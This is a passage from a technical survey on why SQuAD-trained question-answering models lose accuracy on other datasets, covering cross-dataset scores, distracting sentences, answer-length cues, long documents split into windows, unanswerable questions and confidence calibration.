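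A larger model usually scores higher on SQuAD, and its scores on other sets rise as the line predicts. Sengupta and colleagues, however, found that larger BERT models gained little or nothing on the three specialist sets. The two results are compatible if the line is nearly flat for those sets. Awadalla and colleagues found a flatter line for SearchQA, where the contexts are long collections of web snippets. BioASQ, their one medical set, is not among the exceptions they discuss, so it seems to behave much like the general sets. Its contexts and answers are short, unlike those of COVID-QA, CUAD and TechQA.

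Zero-shot and in-context models sat clearly above the line. The best fully fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, yet the two did about equally well on the other sets. In another test, Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples. As the number of examples grew, the SQuAD score improved but effective robustness declined. SQuAD training seems to teach some things that are specific to SQuAD, such as the usual form of an answer, which inflate the SQuAD score and make the drop to other sets look larger.

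The in-context models received only the first 200 tokens of each test passage and could write at most 20 tokens, which limits how far their result extends to contracts or support documents. These settings suit SQuAD but would rule out almost any full clause in CUAD. The models also date from 2022 or earlier.

### Steep falls on general datasets

SQuAD-trained models also lose accuracy on ordinary subjects. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) compares five versions of a BERT-base model, each trained on a different general dataset and tested on all five. Four of the datasets use Wikipedia text: SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA (quiz questions), Natural Questions (searches typed into Google) and QuAC (a student asking a teacher about an article). The fifth, NewsQA, uses CNN articles, and its question writers saw only the headline and a summary. The table gives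 F1 scores.

| Trained on | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

The SQuAD-trained model's score falls to 41.1 on news, about the same as BERT's score on COVID-QA, and to 20.2 on QuAC, even though QuAC's text comes from Wikipedia like SQuAD's. Scores can therefore drop sharply without specialist language.

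Sen and Saffari also trained a model on each test set, so their results, unlike those of Sengupta and colleagues, can separate two causes of the drop in score. Some sets are hard even for a model trained on them, because of harder questions, noisier annotations or missing information. The rest of the drop comes from training on SQuAD instead. On NewsQA, for example, the SQuAD-trained model scores 34.5 points lower than it does on SQuAD. A model trained on NewsQA scores 60.1, which is still 15.5 points below that SQuAD score, so the remaining 19.0 points reflect the wrong training data.

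| Test set | Total fall | Remains after training on that set | Due to training on SQuAD instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26.9 | 2.1 | 24.8 |
| TriviaQA | 28.9 | 16.9 | 12.0 |
| NewsQA | 34.5 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| QuAC | 55.4 | 42.3 | 13.1 |

About three quarters of the fall on QuAC would remain even with the right training data. Sen and Saffari had removed the earlier turns of each conversation, so many questions no longer made full sense. The SQuAD-trained model's score of 20.2 is therefore low mostly because of the test rather than poor transfer. Sengupta and colleagues did not train any model on specialist questions, so their falls of 50 to 84 points combine poor transfer and test difficulty in unknown proportions.

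To find what made some questions easy, Sen and Saffari also counted how many of the five models answered each question correctly and measured the share of its words that occur in the context. More models succeeded when that overlap was high. When a question was unanswerable, however, fewer models correctly returned no answer if the overlap was high. Models seem to look for a sentence that resembles the question, even in a dataset they did not train on. This approach should work less well on TechQA, where people wrote their questions without having seen the document that answers them.

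### Medical questions with short answers, everyday questions with long ones

COVID-QA combines biomedical text with long articles and fairly long answers, but a 2019 competition tested models on biomedical text without those complications. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, gave ten teams training questions from six general datasets, including SQuAD, and tested their systems on 12 others. They cut every context to at most 800 tokens and kept only questions whose answer appeared in it. The best system, an ensemble from Baidu, averaged 72.5 F1 on the 12 sets, and the organisers' own BERT-large model averaged 61.8. As in Awadalla and colleagues' later results, the systems that did best on the training datasets also did best on the new ones.

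| Test set | Source of text | Average context (tokens) | BERT-large F1 | Best system F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAST | Lecture transcripts | 298 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical abstracts | 248 | 66.6 | 75.3 |
| BioProcess | Biology textbook | 94 | 63.6 | 75.6 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 681 | 55.1 | 66.6 |
| TREC | Wikipedia | 792 | 53.6 | 66.8 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 243 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| RACE | School English exams | 349 | 41.4 | 53.5 |

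The models score higher on both biology sets than on two Wikipedia sets and a set of school English exams. Their highest scores in the table are on QAST, whose lectures are about speech and language processing. BERT-large averaged 76.3 on new questions from its six training datasets and scored about 10 points lower on BioASQ, a fifth of RoBERTa's drop from SQuAD to COVID-QA. BERT-large had trained on five datasets besides SQuAD, which may account for some of the difference.

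Fisch and colleagues used ParaphraseRC, the harder of DuoRC's two versions. Their BERT-large, trained on six datasets, scored 55.1, while Sengupta and colleagues' BERT, trained on SQuAD alone, scored 69.3. This difference makes it more likely that Sengupta and colleagues used SelfRC, the easier version.

*RobustQA* (Han, Qi and colleagues, 2023) provides the opposite case, everyday subjects with long answers. Its systems were trained on Natural Questions instead of SQuAD and have to find passages in a large collection before marking an answer, so the scores don't measure reading alone. The extractive model, built on BERT-base, scores 49.4 F1 on Natural Questions but averages 18.8 over eight new fields. It scores higher on biomedicine (28.4) than on recreation (13.1) or lifestyle questions (15.5), such as how to get a free upgrade on a flight. Its lowest score is 9.3, on finance, and there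 is no legal set.

Answers average 2.4 words in the biomedical set, almost the same as the 2.3 in Natural Questions, but 8.7 words in the lifestyle set and 9.4 in finance. The lifestyle, recreation and finance sets also have more how and why questions. The 34-point gap in F1 on the lifestyle set must come mainly from steps after the passage search. Han and colleagues' best search component put a relevant passage in its top five for 69.1% of lifestyle questions, compared with 66.5% for Natural Questions, though lifestyle questions have more accepted answers each, which makes such a hit easier. Han and colleagues also found that, on finance questions where the model had picked a relevant passage, it tended to return a name or short phrase where the annotators had marked a fuller one.

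### Datasets that differ in several ways at once

In Sengupta and colleagues' results, the longer a dataset's documents are, the lower RoBERTa's score. Ranking the datasets by average answer length gives the same order, except that SQuAD and DuoRC change places. Any plausible ranking by how far each dataset's language is from Wikipedia's also gives the same order. With five datasets, document length, answer length and distance from Wikipedia's language each fit the scores about equally well, and so would some mixture of them.

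Awadalla and colleagues tested 350 models, enough to locate the line precisely, but they had only 15 datasets with which to explain why scores are lower on some than on others. Adding datasets helps to some extent. BioASQ has medical text and short answers, while Han and colleagues' lifestyle questions have everyday text and long answers, and the loss is larger on the lifestyle questions. This is evidence against specialist vocabulary as the main cause of the largest falls. The comparison is confounded, though, because experts wrote the BioASQ questions, ordinary internet users wrote the lifestyle ones, and the two sets' annotators followed different instructions.

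Switching datasets changes the text, the question writers, the annotators and the accepted form of an answer all at once. Researchers can therefore use the scores to measure how much accuracy falls, but not to attribute the fall to any one of these changes. To do that, they have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

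## Controlled experiments that change the text or the cues

Miller and colleagues changed the source of the passages and held almost everything else fixed. They built four test sets by SQuAD's original procedure, and one of these, a set of new Wikipedia questions, showed that developers had not overfitted to SQuAD. Other researchers kept SQuAD's passages and altered the cues that help a model find an answer, such as words that the question and the passage share. Very few of these experiments use specialist text.

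### SQuAD's procedure on four sources of text

Miller and colleagues built four question sets from passages in Wikipedia articles on SQuAD's original list, *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods. They sampled passages to match the lengths of SQuAD's. Crowdworkers then wrote and answered questions under SQuAD's instructions, with the same interface, time per passage and inflation-adjusted pay. Each set has between 7,938 and 10,065 questions.

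The researchers ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard exactly as their developers had submitted them. For a human comparison, the researchers answered about 1,000 questions per set themselves. Each of them first answered 500 SQuAD training questions and checked the results against the reference answers, so they had learned SQuAD's conventions just as the models had.

| Source of passages | Average F1 lost by models | Average F1 lost by humans |
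|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Exact match fell further, by 20.0 points on Reddit and 24.8 on Amazon. Stronger models lost less. On Amazon reviews, F1 fell from 92.7 to 80.8 for BERT-large and from 77.2 to 56.2 for a version of BiDAF.

The human scores help show whether faulty questions explain the models' losses. If Reddit posts were too vague to support a clear answer, or if crowdworkers often marked the wrong words, careful readers would lose points too. Human readers did lose about 3 points on Reddit and Amazon, but they lost nearly as much on new Wikipedia articles, so the change of text itself barely lowered their scores. The models lost about 12 points more on Reddit and 16 points more on Amazon than on the new Wikipedia articles, so faulty questions cannot be the whole cause.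 The researchers also reviewed Amazon questions on which the crowdworkers had disagreed and removed bad questions and answers, which changed the models' average score by less than 0.1 points.

The human scores do not rule out that some questions are harder only for models, for instance because they require everyday knowledge that any adult has. The questions also changed along with the text, since people ask different things about a saucepan review than about an article on a medieval king. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of both changes.

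### Attempts to explain the loss by the mix of questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues had sorted SQuAD's questions by type of answer, by the reasoning they require, and by how far the grammar of the question differs from that of the sentence with the answer. Miller and colleagues asked whether a different mix of these types could account for the falls. They took each model's F1 on each type of SQuAD question and weighted it by how common that type is in the new set:

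predicted F1 = Σₜ q(t) × F1(t)

Here q(t) is the share of type t in the new set, and F1(t) is the model's score on that type in SQuAD. Suppose a model scores 100 when the answer is a noun phrase and 75 when it is a place. If the two types are equally common, its overall score is 87.5. In a new set with 30% noun phrases and 70% places, its predicted score is 82.5.

The models lost 14.0 points on Reddit. The mix of answer types predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, the measure of grammar predicted 1.9, and the mix of reasoning types predicted almost no loss. Small differences in the number of words or sentences per passage did not explain the losses either.

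The method can detect only a change in the mix of question types, because it assumes that a model does as well on a given type in a Reddit post as in a Wikipedia article. In samples of 192 questions per set, about a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions required world knowledge to match the question's wording with the passage's, compared with 8.3% in SQuAD. A reader who sees "it died after a week" in a kettle review knows how long the kettle lasted, but that may take a kind of knowledge that SQuAD seldom requires. If so, the model's score within that question type also falls, and the formula doesn't account for the drop. Miller and colleagues left open why models do so much better on newspaper articles than on reviews.

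### Everyday text compared with specialist sets

On Miller and colleagues' test sets, BERT-large lost 2.1 points on the *New York Times*, 11.5 on Reddit and 11.9 on Amazon. In Sengupta and colleagues' tests, BERT lost 46 points on COVID-QA, 73 on CUAD and 79 on TechQA, four to seven times as much as on Reddit or Amazon. Miller and colleagues' sets share several features with SQuAD that the specialist sets wholly or partly lack: short passages, several reference answers, an instruction to mark the shortest answer, and question writers who could see the passage. The larger loss on the specialist sets could come from these missing features, from specialist language, or from both.

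The experiment does not limit how much accuracy a model might lose on specialist language, because none of its passages are specialist. Medical articles contain terms that a general model has rarely met, which might reduce accuracy more than the informal style of a review does. But they are also edited prose, like the newspaper articles on which BERT-large lost little accuracy. The best available hint is the loss of about 10 points on BioASQ in Fisch and colleagues' tests, which is close to the loss on Reddit and Amazon, though their BERT-large was trained on other datasets as well as SQuAD.

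Repeating SQuAD's procedure on journal articles or contracts would give a better estimate. It would need separate human baselines for specialists and lay readers. If lay readers also lost many points, the loss would reflect missing knowledge of the field and not only a weakness of models.

### Distracting sentences

Miller and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose on new text, and experiments with altered passages give some idea of why that accuracy was fragile. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage. To produce it, a program first changes some words of the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It then combines the altered question with a fake answer of the same type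 as the true one to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that conflicts with the true answer.

Jia and Liang made up to five such sentences per question and scored each model on the one that lowered its score most. The average F1 of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With a randomly chosen sentence, the models' average was 46.6, calculated from the paper's figures, while human readers fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. When one of the four main models went wrong, it marked words inside the added sentence 96.6% of the time. Another version of the test added meaningless strings of common words and words from the question, which reduced the four models' average F1 to 6.7.

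The models withstood the added sentence best when the passage repeated the question's wording. Of the questions that one BiDAF system still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) estimated how much each input word contributed to a SQuAD model's output on 100 of Jia and Liang's examples. It found that an added sentence could mislead the model when important question words had little influence on its answer. In a question about Super Bowl XXIV, for example, the word "Super" had little influence.

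All 16 of Jia and Liang's models predate BERT. When Miller and colleagues ran a larger collection of models on the same test, each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.5 extra points on the altered passages, so newer models had improved without closing the gap. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports that ELECTRA-base, a more recent encoder model, still fell from 85.5 EM on SQuAD to 68.9 on the same test in baseline runs. That 16.6-point drop may understate the effect of the alterations, because public versions of the test mix altered passages with unaltered ones. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) reports 45.3 EM on 728 questions with a distracting sentence and 74.7 on the rest.

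Training on altered passages can raise a model's score on those alterations without preparing it for slightly different ones. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on altered passages and raised its F1 on their test from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar wrong answers. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh closed nearly the whole gap, with 89.9 EM on altered passages. But they trained on 10,570 SQuAD examples, exactly the size of the development set, so their model may have seen the test questions in training.

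### Shuffled passages and shortened questions

Sen and Saffari tested whether models use the order of sentences in a passage and the full wording of the question. When they shuffled the sentences of each SQuAD passage, their BERT model's F1 fell only from 75.6 to 70.5. The same change lowered F1 by 12 points on NewsQA and 20 on TriviaQA, whose contexts average more than 700 words. Sentence order seems to matter more in long documents, where most specialist questions have their answers.

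They next shortened the questions. The SQuAD model scored 36.4 with only the first half of each question, 22.8 with only the first word, and 49.5 with no question at all. The last score doesn't prove that the model ignores questions, because about half of the test questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer, so a model that never answers would score about 50. The first-word results are better evidence. A simple rule that returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and so on scored 30.0 on SQuAD, although unanswerable questions may have raised that score too.

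Sen and Saffari changed questions such as "Who was the Norse leader?" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader?" and counted how often models still gave the original answer. The SQuAD model almost never did, but it may have relied on a cue that the question writers left in the data. In its training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable, so the model could do well by returning no answer to questions containing these words. This would mislead it on a question like "What doesn't the warranty cover?", which most warranties answer.

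### Where the answer is and how long it is

Because an encoder model learns start and end positions, it could learn to favour certain positions whatever the text contains. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answer is in the first sentence. This model scored 37.5 F1 on the normal development set and 12.1 on questions whose answer is in a later sentence. A model trained on a random sample of the same size scored 85.1 on the normal development set.

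Ordinary SQuAD training does not have this effect, even though about a third of the answers are in the first sentence. BERT trained on the full set scored 88.7 on first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the others. Position is therefore a poor explanation for errors on Wikipedia paragraphs, but this may not hold for long documents. A SQuAD passage usually ends well before BERT's input limit, while a window cut from a contract fills the whole input, so an answer near its end would be at a position where SQuAD answers rarely occur. Ko and colleagues did not test this because they worked only with single paragraphs.

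They also found a remedy for skewed data. During training, they added the known frequency of answers in each sentence to the model's output, with a weight that the model learned. This reduced the benefit of learning the pattern itself. They removed the added term at test time. The method raised the score from 37.5 to 81.6.

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) made the broadest recent comparison of such cues. They examined ten SQuAD-trained models, including five among the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For each of five cues, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the cue helps to answer and those it does not, and measured the relative fall in exact match between the groups.

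Answer length had the largest effect, with scores falling by 10% to 17% depending on the model. The distance between the answer and words from the question came second, with a fall of 4% to 12%. The other three cues, which concern named entities and words common to the question and answer, each had an effect of less than 4%. BERT-base had the largest fall for answer length, 16.8%, so if it scored 85 on questions with answers of typical length, it would score about 71 on questions with answers of atypical length.

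These losses are far smaller than those on specialist sets, but they come from changing one cue at a time on Wikipedia text, while a specialist set can remove several cues at once. Answer length, which caused the largest loss of the five cues, is also one of the features that change most on the specialist sets.

Štefánik and colleagues also explain why tests on other general datasets can miss the problem. They trained RoBERTa-large on several of these datasets, and the models relied on the same cues. The average fall was 15% after training on TriviaQA and 16% after SearchQA, compared with 3% after SQuAD. A model can therefore rely on a cue learned from one dataset and still score well on another. The ten models' ranking by Natural Questions scores was almost unrelated to how heavily they relied on the cues, although their ranking by TriviaQA scores came much closer. None of the datasets came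 from a specialist field.

### The same cues in specialist documents

*Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports a 53% word overlap between questions and passages in SQuAD. The overlap should be lower in TechQA, whose question writers had not seen the document. For example, an administrator who asks IBM's forum why the console "freezes after the update" may need a Technote that describes an "unresponsive interface" following a "fix pack". A model that relies on repeated words would miss that passage and might select an unrelated one that mentions freezing or updates. Similarly, CUAD's fixed category descriptions can differ in wording from the contract clauses they describe.

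Low overlap cannot be the main explanation for COVID-QA, however, because its question writers could see the answer. Another possible cause is the length of its articles, which probably contain many sentences that resemble the question without answering it. These would act like Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, one of which misled most models.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would sort specialist questions by their word overlap with the passage and run a SQuAD-trained model on each group. The nearest evidence on span selection comes from models trained on medical questions. *Clinical Reading Comprehension* (Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun, 2020) examines emrQA, a dataset of template-generated questions about patients' notes. In samples of 50 answers from each of the dataset's two main parts, 96% and 100% repeated the question's key phrase. *XAIQA* (2023) likewise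 describes many emrQA examples as direct string matches.

Yue and colleagues then asked medical experts for 50 new questions about notes from a different collection, and used them to test two models trained on emrQA. ClinicalBERT is a BERT model with additional pretraining on clinical notes, and DocReader is an older system. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Test questions | DocReader | ClinicalBERT |
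|---|---|---|
| emrQA's own test set | 94.9 | 93.1 |
| New notes, emrQA templates (12 questions) | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| New notes, reworded emrQA questions (21) | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| New notes, entirely new questions (17) | 35.4 | 48.8 |

Both models had been trained on clinical notes and clinical questions, yet rewording the questions lowered their scores by 11 to 14 points beyond the loss from new notes. The groups are small, and a single question in the first is worth over 8 points, so the order of the rows is more informative than the size of the differences between them. In a larger test, Yue and colleagues replaced medical terms in more than 100,000 emrQA test questions with synonyms or abbreviations. Giving DocReader information from a medical knowledge base raised its F1 on these questions by about 5 points, so part of the difficulty was recognising the same drug or disease under another name.

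Distracting sentences also lower accuracy in medicine, at least for prompted models that answer multiple-choice questions. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, added a sentence to each case in a set of US medical licensing questions. In one case, the patient's aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, and a model changes its answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells. Accuracy fell by 19 to 32 percentage points in nine open models, including MedGemma, which Google adapted to medicine and which fell from 73.3% to 51.9%.

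Hong and colleagues chose the sentences that most misled another model, so ordinary clinical notes would probably reduce accuracy less. On an earlier set of similar distractors, the same models lost 7 to 13 points. When the researchers blocked four of the models from attending to the added sentence, average accuracy rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to what it was without the sentence. Those models had the knowledge to answer but lost accuracy because a medical word in an irrelevant sentence led them to a wrong option. Medical training did not prevent this, but the experiment did not involve span selection or SQuAD training.

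## Analyses of outputs: short answers, long documents and questions with no answer

Štefánik and colleagues found that SQuAD-trained models rely on answer length more than on any other cue tested, but the study covered only Wikipedia text. Sengupta and colleagues examined length on the specialist datasets by comparing the spans their models returned with the reference answers. Outputs show what form the errors take, such as answers that stop too early or answers to questions the document doesn't answer. They are weaker evidence about causes, because a model that cuts the right answer short and a model that selects text from the wrong page can return spans of the same length.

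### How long the returned answers are

The table gives average lengths in characters.

| Test set | Reference answers | RoBERTa | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 19 | 18 | 18 | 25 |
| DuoRC | 14 | 14 | 15 | 66 |
| COVID-QA | 93 | 26 | 29 | 987 |
| CUAD | 120 | 20 | 34 | 5,261 |
| TechQA | 157 | 27 | 18 | 4,303 |

RoBERTa's answers are about as long as the reference answers on SQuAD and DuoRC. On the three specialist sets they average 20 to 27 characters, or roughly four words, and none of its TechQA answers reaches 115 characters. These short answers are part of the reason Sengupta and colleagues think RoBERTa overfitted.

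Suppose that a prediction lies wholly inside the reference answer and has a fraction r of its length. Precision is then 1 and recall is r, so

F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

On COVID-QA, r is 26/93, or 0.28, which gives an F1 of 0.43. RoBERTa scored 0.40, so short answers alone could account for most of its loss there. The same calculation gives an F1 of 0.28 on CUAD and 0.29 on TechQA, where RoBERTa scored only 0.08 and 0.06.

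The CUAD and TechQA estimates are too generous, however, because the reference averages seem to count unanswerable questions as zeros. Consistent with this, Hendrycks and colleagues found that 0.25% of a contract is relevant to each category. That is 117 characters in an average test contract, close to the 120 in the table. If only 1,244 of the 4,182 test questions have an answer, the marked text averages 404 characters per answerable question. For TechQA, the corrected average is 304.

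| Test set | Estimated F1, averages as published | Estimated F1, answerable questions only | RoBERTa's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| CUAD | 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.08 |
| TechQA | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The lower CUAD figure comes from counting the 404 characters as one clause, and the higher figure from counting them as two. After the correction, short answers could explain most of the loss on CUAD too, but they still could not explain the loss on TechQA, where RoBERTa must often have marked the wrong place.

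These estimates are rough guides, not bounds, because they use average lengths. Suppose two reference answers have 20 and 180 characters, and a model returns 20 correct characters for each. The formula gives 0.33, but the model scores 1.0 on the first and 0.2 on the second, an average of 0.6. Scores on COVID-QA are similarly uneven. RoBERTa matched 21.9% of the reference answers exactly, and those matches supply more than half of its 40.2 F1 points. Its other answers have an average F1 of only 23.

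The same caution applies to CUAD. Its categories include document names and dates, which are short enough for RoBERTa to return whole. The 102 test contracts should contain well over a hundred of these, but RoBERTa had only about 50 exact matches in all, and its remaining answers average less than 4 F1 points. It therefore probably missed many clauses completely. Counting how many predictions fall inside the reference answer would separate missed clauses from those returned only in part.

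### Whether longer answers help BiDAF

BiDAF scored higher than RoBERTa on CUAD and TechQA. Sengupta and colleagues attribute this to BiDAF's longer spans, which cover more of the context and so share more words with the reference. The averages do not fit that explanation. A 5,261-character prediction that contains the whole of a 120-character answer has perfect recall but a precision of 0.02, which gives an F1 of about 0.04, whereas BiDAF scored 0.17. A 404-character answer would raise the F1 to only 0.14. On COVID-QA, where every question has an answer, the same calculation gives 0.17 against a reported 0.38.

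A few enormous spans probably inflate the average lengths. Sengupta and colleagues plotted the lengths of BiDAF's TechQA answers on a scale that ended at around 1,000 characters, the length of the longest reference answers, and only 278 of the 310 fitted. For the average to reach 4,303 characters, the other 32 must have averaged more than 30,000, which is many pages of a support document. Spans that long have F1 scores close to zero, so BiDAF's score must come mainly from its answers of ordinary length. In their earlier abstract, Sengupta and colleagues had warned against tying a model's performance to the length of its predictions.

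### How splitting a document adds wrong candidates

BERT and RoBERTa process long documents in windows of at most 512 tokens. If text averages about five characters per token, as in SQuAD, and each window leaves room for the question, an average document needs about 13 windows in COVID-QA, 21 in the CUAD test set and 41 in TechQA's development set. Overlapping the windows to avoid splitting an answer raises these numbers.

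Each additional window adds another candidate answer. Suppose a model always finds the right span in the window that contains it, but the best candidate in each other window has an independent 5% chance of outscoring it. The right span then scores highest with probability 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of other windows. That is 54% for COVID-QA, 36% for CUAD and 13% for TechQA. A SQuAD paragraph fits in one window, so the model would make no such errors there. The 5% is only illustrative, but the calculation shows how a small weakness that doesn't affect SQuAD scores can cause a large loss of accuracy on long documents.

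Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Machine Reading Comprehension for Health Care Applications*, measured this loss on COVID-QA by shortening the article before the model read it. One method kept the six paragraphs that a retrieval model ranked highest. Another used models trained to estimate how much each sentence would help, and kept the sentences rated most useful along with their neighbours. In the ideal case, the model received only the paragraph containing the answer. They tested a RoBERTa model and BioBERT, a version of BERT further pretrained on biomedical articles. The RoBERTa model had been trained on COVID-QA's own questions, unlike the models that Sengupta and colleagues tested. The table gives F1 scores.

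| Text supplied | RoBERTa | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 72.4 | 54.0 |
| Six best-ranked paragraphs | 72.4 | 59.1 |
| Most useful sentences | 74.4 | 59.7 |
| Paragraph with the answer | 75.7 | 64.4 |

Even a perfect choice of paragraph adds only 3 points for RoBERTa and 10 for BioBERT. The RoBERTa figure may understate how much long articles reduce accuracy, because Nguyen and colleagues used a model that Möller and colleagues had already fine-tuned on COVID-QA, and its training data may have included some of the test questions. BioBERT's 10-point gain is substantial, but its F1 of 64.4 on a single relevant paragraph is still far below 90. A model trained only on SQuAD might gain more, because it was never trained to choose between windows. Testing one on the answer paragraphs alone would show how much of its 50-point loss comes from long articles.

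Shortening can also remove text that the model needs. One COVID-QA question asks why lactic acid bacteria are an attractive way to deliver a live influenza vaccine. The answer is in a sentence that begins with "It" and never names the bacteria. RoBERTa returned no answer when given only that sentence, but its F1 was 0.92 when it was also given the previous sentence, which names them. Splitting a document into windows can also separate a sentence from earlier text it depends on. This dependence is common in contracts, where a clause may use a term defined 30 pages earlier.

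### Questions with several answers

An encoder model that marks one start and one end can return only one span. Yoon, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence tagging for biomedical extractive question answering*, argue that this suits biomedicine badly, because a question may have several answers, such as the symptoms of a disease or the genes in a biochemical pathway. They sorted 50 questions that doctors asked at work and 50 searches from PubMed, the database of medical articles. Among the questions that a phrase or a list of phrases could answer, a larger share needed lists than in Natural Questions.

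Single-span training also gives the model contradictory signals. If a passage names four correct genes, each training example marks one as the answer and treats the other three as wrong. Yoon and colleagues replaced the start and end scores with a tag that marks each token as the beginning of an answer, inside one or outside any, so the model can mark any number of answers at once. On BioASQ's list questions, this improved F1 over the earlier approach by 3.80% on one year's test set and 6.22% on the next year's.

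Those gains are small compared with the losses on the specialist sets. Of the three sets, only CUAD has questions with several reference spans. If about 30% of its 20,910 pairings of contract and category have an answer, its 13,101 marked clauses average about two per answerable question. When a category has several clauses in one contract, Hendrycks and colleagues add a separate training example for each, so their models receive the same contradictory signals. A model that returns one of two equally long clauses scores 0.67 if the scoring rule joins the clauses into one reference, and 1.0 if it accepts either one.

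### Questions with no answer

SQuAD 1.1, the original version, has no unanswerable questions, but they make up about 70% of CUAD's test set and almost half of TechQA's development set.

Two sets of published scores make it possible to work out how often the models did so. Sengupta and colleagues reported an F1 of 39.45 for BiDAF on TechQA in their abstract, but 14.56 in the later paper, although the average length of its answers was the same. The figures agree if the later score covers only the 160 answerable questions and the earlier one covers all 310, with full marks for correctly returning nothing. BiDAF must then have returned nothing for 99 of the 150 unanswerable questions:

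(0.1456 × 160 + 99) / 310 = 0.3945

The same calculation reproduces the earlier scores of BERT and RoBERTa if each returned nothing for only 5 of the 150. It also accounts for the small remaining difference between BERT's two CUAD scores. BERT's 4.63 over all the test questions fits if it returned nothing for 7 of the 2,938 questions without an answer and marked a clause for the other 99.8%. It is unclear why BiDAF, which trained on the same questions, returned nothing so much more often.

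A model that always gives an answer loses points on questions that have none. Even if it read contracts perfectly, it would score only 30 on CUAD when all questions count. This limit does not explain RoBERTa's 7.7 or BERT's 15.0, because those scores seem to cover only the questions that have an answer.

Current systems still often fail to recognise that a clause is missing. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave whole CUAD contracts to 19 prompted models from around mid-2025 and told them to reply "no related clause" when nothing applied. GPT-4.1 gave that reply wrongly for 7.1% of the test cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1.1%. The opposite error, producing a clause when none applied, was more common. Precision and recall can be calculated from the paper's F1 and F2 scores (F2 gives recall more weight), and they imply that GPT-4.1 made this error on about a fifth of the questions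 that had no matching clause, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on nearly half.

### Confidence on unfamiliar data

A developer might try withholding any answer to which the model gives a low probability. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested this with a BERT-base model trained on SQuAD 1.1. They mixed SQuAD questions with equal numbers from another general dataset, such as NewsQA or TriviaQA. When the model gave its answer a probability of about 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the other datasets. A threshold that suits SQuAD therefore lets through too many wrong answers on the others.

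Kamath and colleagues then trained a second model, a calibrator, to predict whether the first had answered correctly. Its inputs were the first model's five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on SQuAD and one other dataset and tested it on a mixture that included a third. If a system must get 80% of its answers right, it can answer 48% of the questions using the first model's probabilities and 56% using the calibrator. A perfect calibrator would allow 75%. Without passage length as an input, the calibrator allowed only 52%, perhaps because a longer passage offers more candidate answers.

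The calibrator had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source. A system that reads only contracts would therefore gain little from it, although the system's raw probabilities could still be far too high. None of the datasets came from a specialist field, so models could be more or less overconfident on medical or legal text than on news and trivia.

Confidence did little to identify unanswerable questions. With the best possible threshold for SQuAD 2.0, Kamath and colleagues' model reached 53.1 EM using its own probabilities and 54.0 using the calibrator, compared with 48.9 for a baseline that treated every question as unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 closely resemble the answerable ones, so a clause plainly missing from a contract might be easier to detect. BERT's results on CUAD show only that it cannot detect missing clauses without a threshold.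 Later work has not removed the need for data from the new field. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fits a calibrator on TriviaQA and applies it unchanged to Natural Questions, but warns that its method offers no comparable guarantee once the dataset changes.

### How strict EM and F1 are on long answers

Some answers scored as errors are acceptable. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 of their system's confident errors on TriviaQA. In 62, the system had given a valid alternative answer or a slightly different span. The figure was 34 out of 100 on HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions that require several steps of reasoning.

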